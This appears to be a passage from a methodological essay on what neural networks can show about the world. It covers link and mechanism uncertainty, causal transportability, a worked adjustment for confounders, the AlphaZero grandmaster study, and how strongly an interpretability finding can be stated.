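In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2020) argues that the main obstacle to learning from neural networks is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. People often blame the networks' opacity instead. Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

One network detects skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link between the network and the disease is strong. Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about a patient's health. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions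 to order tests.

The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it picked out the gay man in a pair 91% of the time and the gay woman 83% of the time. Its developers wanted to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and facial features. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network relied on the shape of people's faces or on their grooming and choice of photograph.

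This example also suggests an objection to Sullivan. To find out whether the network relied on face shape or grooming, we would have to examine the network, so opacity can be part of the reason the link is uncertain. Sullivan allows for this in later work, saying that the higher-level features a model relies on matter but its inner details don't. Interventions can help to identify those features. Even so, a network that relied only on face shape would show at most that face shape and orientation are associated in these photographs, and would provide no evidence about hormones.

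Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that machine-learning models already have an empirical link to their subject, because training fits them to data. Jensen argues that researchers instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the patterns, a gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". Jensen compares the networks to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining what produces it, as Kepler's ellipses described the planets' orbits. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a similar comparison, on the grounds that people can build such models mostly without theory from the field concerned.

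Jensen's term fits causal questions better because it names the missing knowledge. In the Alzheimer's study, for example, the new blood samples gave some support to the link between fragment length and the disease, but the mechanism behind it is unknown. The practical advice is much the same on either view, since studying the network alone can't remove either kind of uncertainty.

### When a causal result carries over

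Scientists regularly apply causal results from one setting to another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when a result can justifiably be applied this way, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where the population is older.

Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 2% of older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6%. If only 40% of New Yorkers are young, the effect there should be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2%. In general, with $z$ for the age group and an asterisk for New York,

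$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

This calculation assumes that the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities. It can go wrong if researchers replace age with something correlated with it, such as language skills. Suppose those skills differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result needs correcting if the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, but not if the cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply learn languages younger. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so researchers need to know why the skills differ.

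Pearl and Bareinboim start with a causal diagram that two populations share, and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, an experiment in the first population doesn't help, and researchers have to establish the effect from scratch in the second.

A network and its subject are usually in that position. A transformer trained on gene activity may have an internal value for gene A and a prediction for gene B. The model's weights connect these two, whereas chemistry connects the genes in a cell. Ordinary training does not require any of these mechanisms to match. The causal arrows may even point in opposite directions, as in the network that predicted snow from snowploughs. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory does not cover such reversals.

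The conditions are much easier to meet when researchers apply a finding from one set of prompts to another on the same network, because the network's equations stay the same and only the mix of prompts changes. Suppose a patch raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on English prompts and by 10 on French ones. The average effect is 25 points on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 13 points for users who write 90% of their prompts in French. Reweighting by language in this way works if language is the only relevant difference between the test prompts and the users' prompts. Joshi and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers use the theory of transportability to decide when their conclusions carry over.

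### From the network to an experiment

Suppose Laura finds an internal value in her network that tracks the Portuguese grade. When she raises that value, the predicted maths grade goes up. If the result passes the checks for dormant routes and unnatural activations, she can conclude that the value affects the prediction rather than merely accompanying it.

She should then repeat the experiment on networks trained from different starting weights and on other types of model. *But Are You Sure?* warns that two nearly optimal models may have "vastly different explanations". If only 3 of 20 networks rely on the Portuguese grade, her finding applies only to those three. If all 20 do, it isn't an accident of one training run, but it could still come from a chance pattern in the records, because all 20 networks were trained on the same students' data.

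Fresh data can rule that out. Laura could collect grades from other schools and check, without using the network, whether high grades in one subject still go with high grades in the other. The pattern would probably disappear if it had come from a few teachers in the original schools who marked generously in both subjects.

Next comes adjustment for common causes. Suppose half the students have high Portuguese grades and half have low ones, and the network predicts these maths grades:

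| Portuguese grade | Studies little | Studies a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 13 |
| High | 10 | 14 |

Suppose also that 80% of the students with high Portuguese grades study a lot, compared with 20% of those with low grades. The average prediction is then 13.2 for the high group and 9.8 for the low group, a gap of 3.4 points. To adjust for study time, Laura reweights both groups to match all students, half of whom study a lot. The averages become 12 and 11, so only 1 point of the gap remains.

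That point is the causal effect if the network predicts accurately, study time is the only common cause, and Portuguese grades don't affect study time. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a common way of plotting a model's average predictions performs this adjustment. But if ambitious parents also improve both grades and the records don't mention the parents, their influence may explain the remaining point.

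Laura could remove that doubt with an experiment. She would offer tutoring in Portuguese to half the students, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' maths grades. If the groups were large enough, neither ambitious parents nor earlier skill in maths could explain a difference. The experiment would show the effect of tutoring, but tutoring might help simply because an adult pays attention to the student. Laura could test this by offering the other half tutoring in history. To apply the result in another country, she would have to ask how the schools there differ.

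These steps are ordered roughly from least to most expensive. As with Geneformer and the heart cells, the result of the final experiment would still be valid even if Laura had misunderstood her network. The earlier steps are worth taking because they keep her from running expensive trials on poor guesses.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested findings from AlphaZero's neural network on people. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It combines the network with a search through possible sequences of moves. The network isn't a transformer, but it has internal activations.

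To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they collected positions where two versions of it, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries such that

$$v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$$

at every step, where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the activations in the chosen and the worse line. They treated each such vector as a candidate concept.

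Two filters removed most candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in the relevant positions, and it eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games, and it eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

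Four grandmasters then took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. They solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the scores:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
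|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle from the first round, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn move weakens the defence around the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. The grandmaster who was given this puzzle moved the bishop straight to that square. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

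The study provides some evidence that strong players can learn from a few examples to choose AlphaZero's moves more often. It doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves in general. They controlled for something similar when teaching the earlier versions of AlphaZero, which improved less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters had no such comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

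The study also counted a grandmaster's move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is so strong that its moves are usually good, but a more direct test would play out both moves many times against a strong opponent.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. AlphaZero trained on the consequences of its own moves, and the real rules of chess determined those consequences. Its training data therefore contained interventions, which most scientific data sets lack.

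### One finding at five strengths

Researchers can describe a single result in ways that need very different evidence. Take the gene example from the start, where setting one activation to zero lowers a transformer's prediction for gene B:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Setting this activation to zero lowered the prediction for gene B by 12% on average in 2,000 test cells. | The measurements, with the choice of cells and of zero as the replacement value |
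| 2. The network uses this activation to predict gene B. | Similar results with natural replacement values and in new cells, and checks for dormant routes and backups |
| 3. The activation represents the activity of gene A. | It follows gene A and not merely genes that vary with it, and changing it alters other predictions as a change in gene A should |
| 4. In cells of this type, genes A and B tend to be active together. | Measurements of both genes in fresh cells, preferably from another laboratory |
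| 5. In cells of this type, gene A raises the activity of gene B. | An experiment that changes gene A in living cells and measures gene B, or observations with defensible assumptions about common causes |

A biologist could establish the fourth and fifth claims without a network. The first three together don't imply the fifth, since a third gene may control both A and B.

An author with evidence only for the second claim can still propose the fifth as a hypothesis. "This suggests testing whether gene A raises gene B" is accurate and probably more useful to a biologist than "the model has discovered that gene A regulates gene B".

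### Are these standards too strict?

Scientists often learn about one thing by studying another, such as a simulation or a laboratory mouse, but they need evidence that connects the stand-in to the real subject. The same requirement applies when they use a neural network to learn about the world.

Sullivan discusses a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. A coin moves to an empty square whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, although no coin requires a majority of its own kind. The simulation isn't opaque, since anyone can follow every step, but it showed only that mild preferences *could* produce segregation. Limited evidence that such preferences do affect where people live came years later, from studies of real cities.

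Networks can support similar claims about what is possible. If a network accurately predicts a disease from medical records, the records must contain information about who will develop it. This finding about the world holds even if nobody understands the network.

Schelling's simulation had the advantage of starting from a definite hypothesis about why people move, which researchers could go out and test. Sullivan points out in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that machine-learning models start from data instead of a theory. Other simulators can represent many known causes explicitly, with parts that correspond to parts of the real system. Mice share ancestors and much of their biology with people, so there is good reason to expect some mechanisms to match, but a drug that works in mice still has to pass trials in people.

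Another version of the objection is that a deployed network is itself part of the world. This is correct, and it changes which claims need outside evidence. If a hospital uses a network to decide which patients a doctor sees first, engineers can change an activation and check whether different patients move to the front of the queue. This is an experiment on the system they want to understand, so they don't need to show that the network resembles anything else. But to claim that the new order saves lives, they have to find out what happens to the patients.
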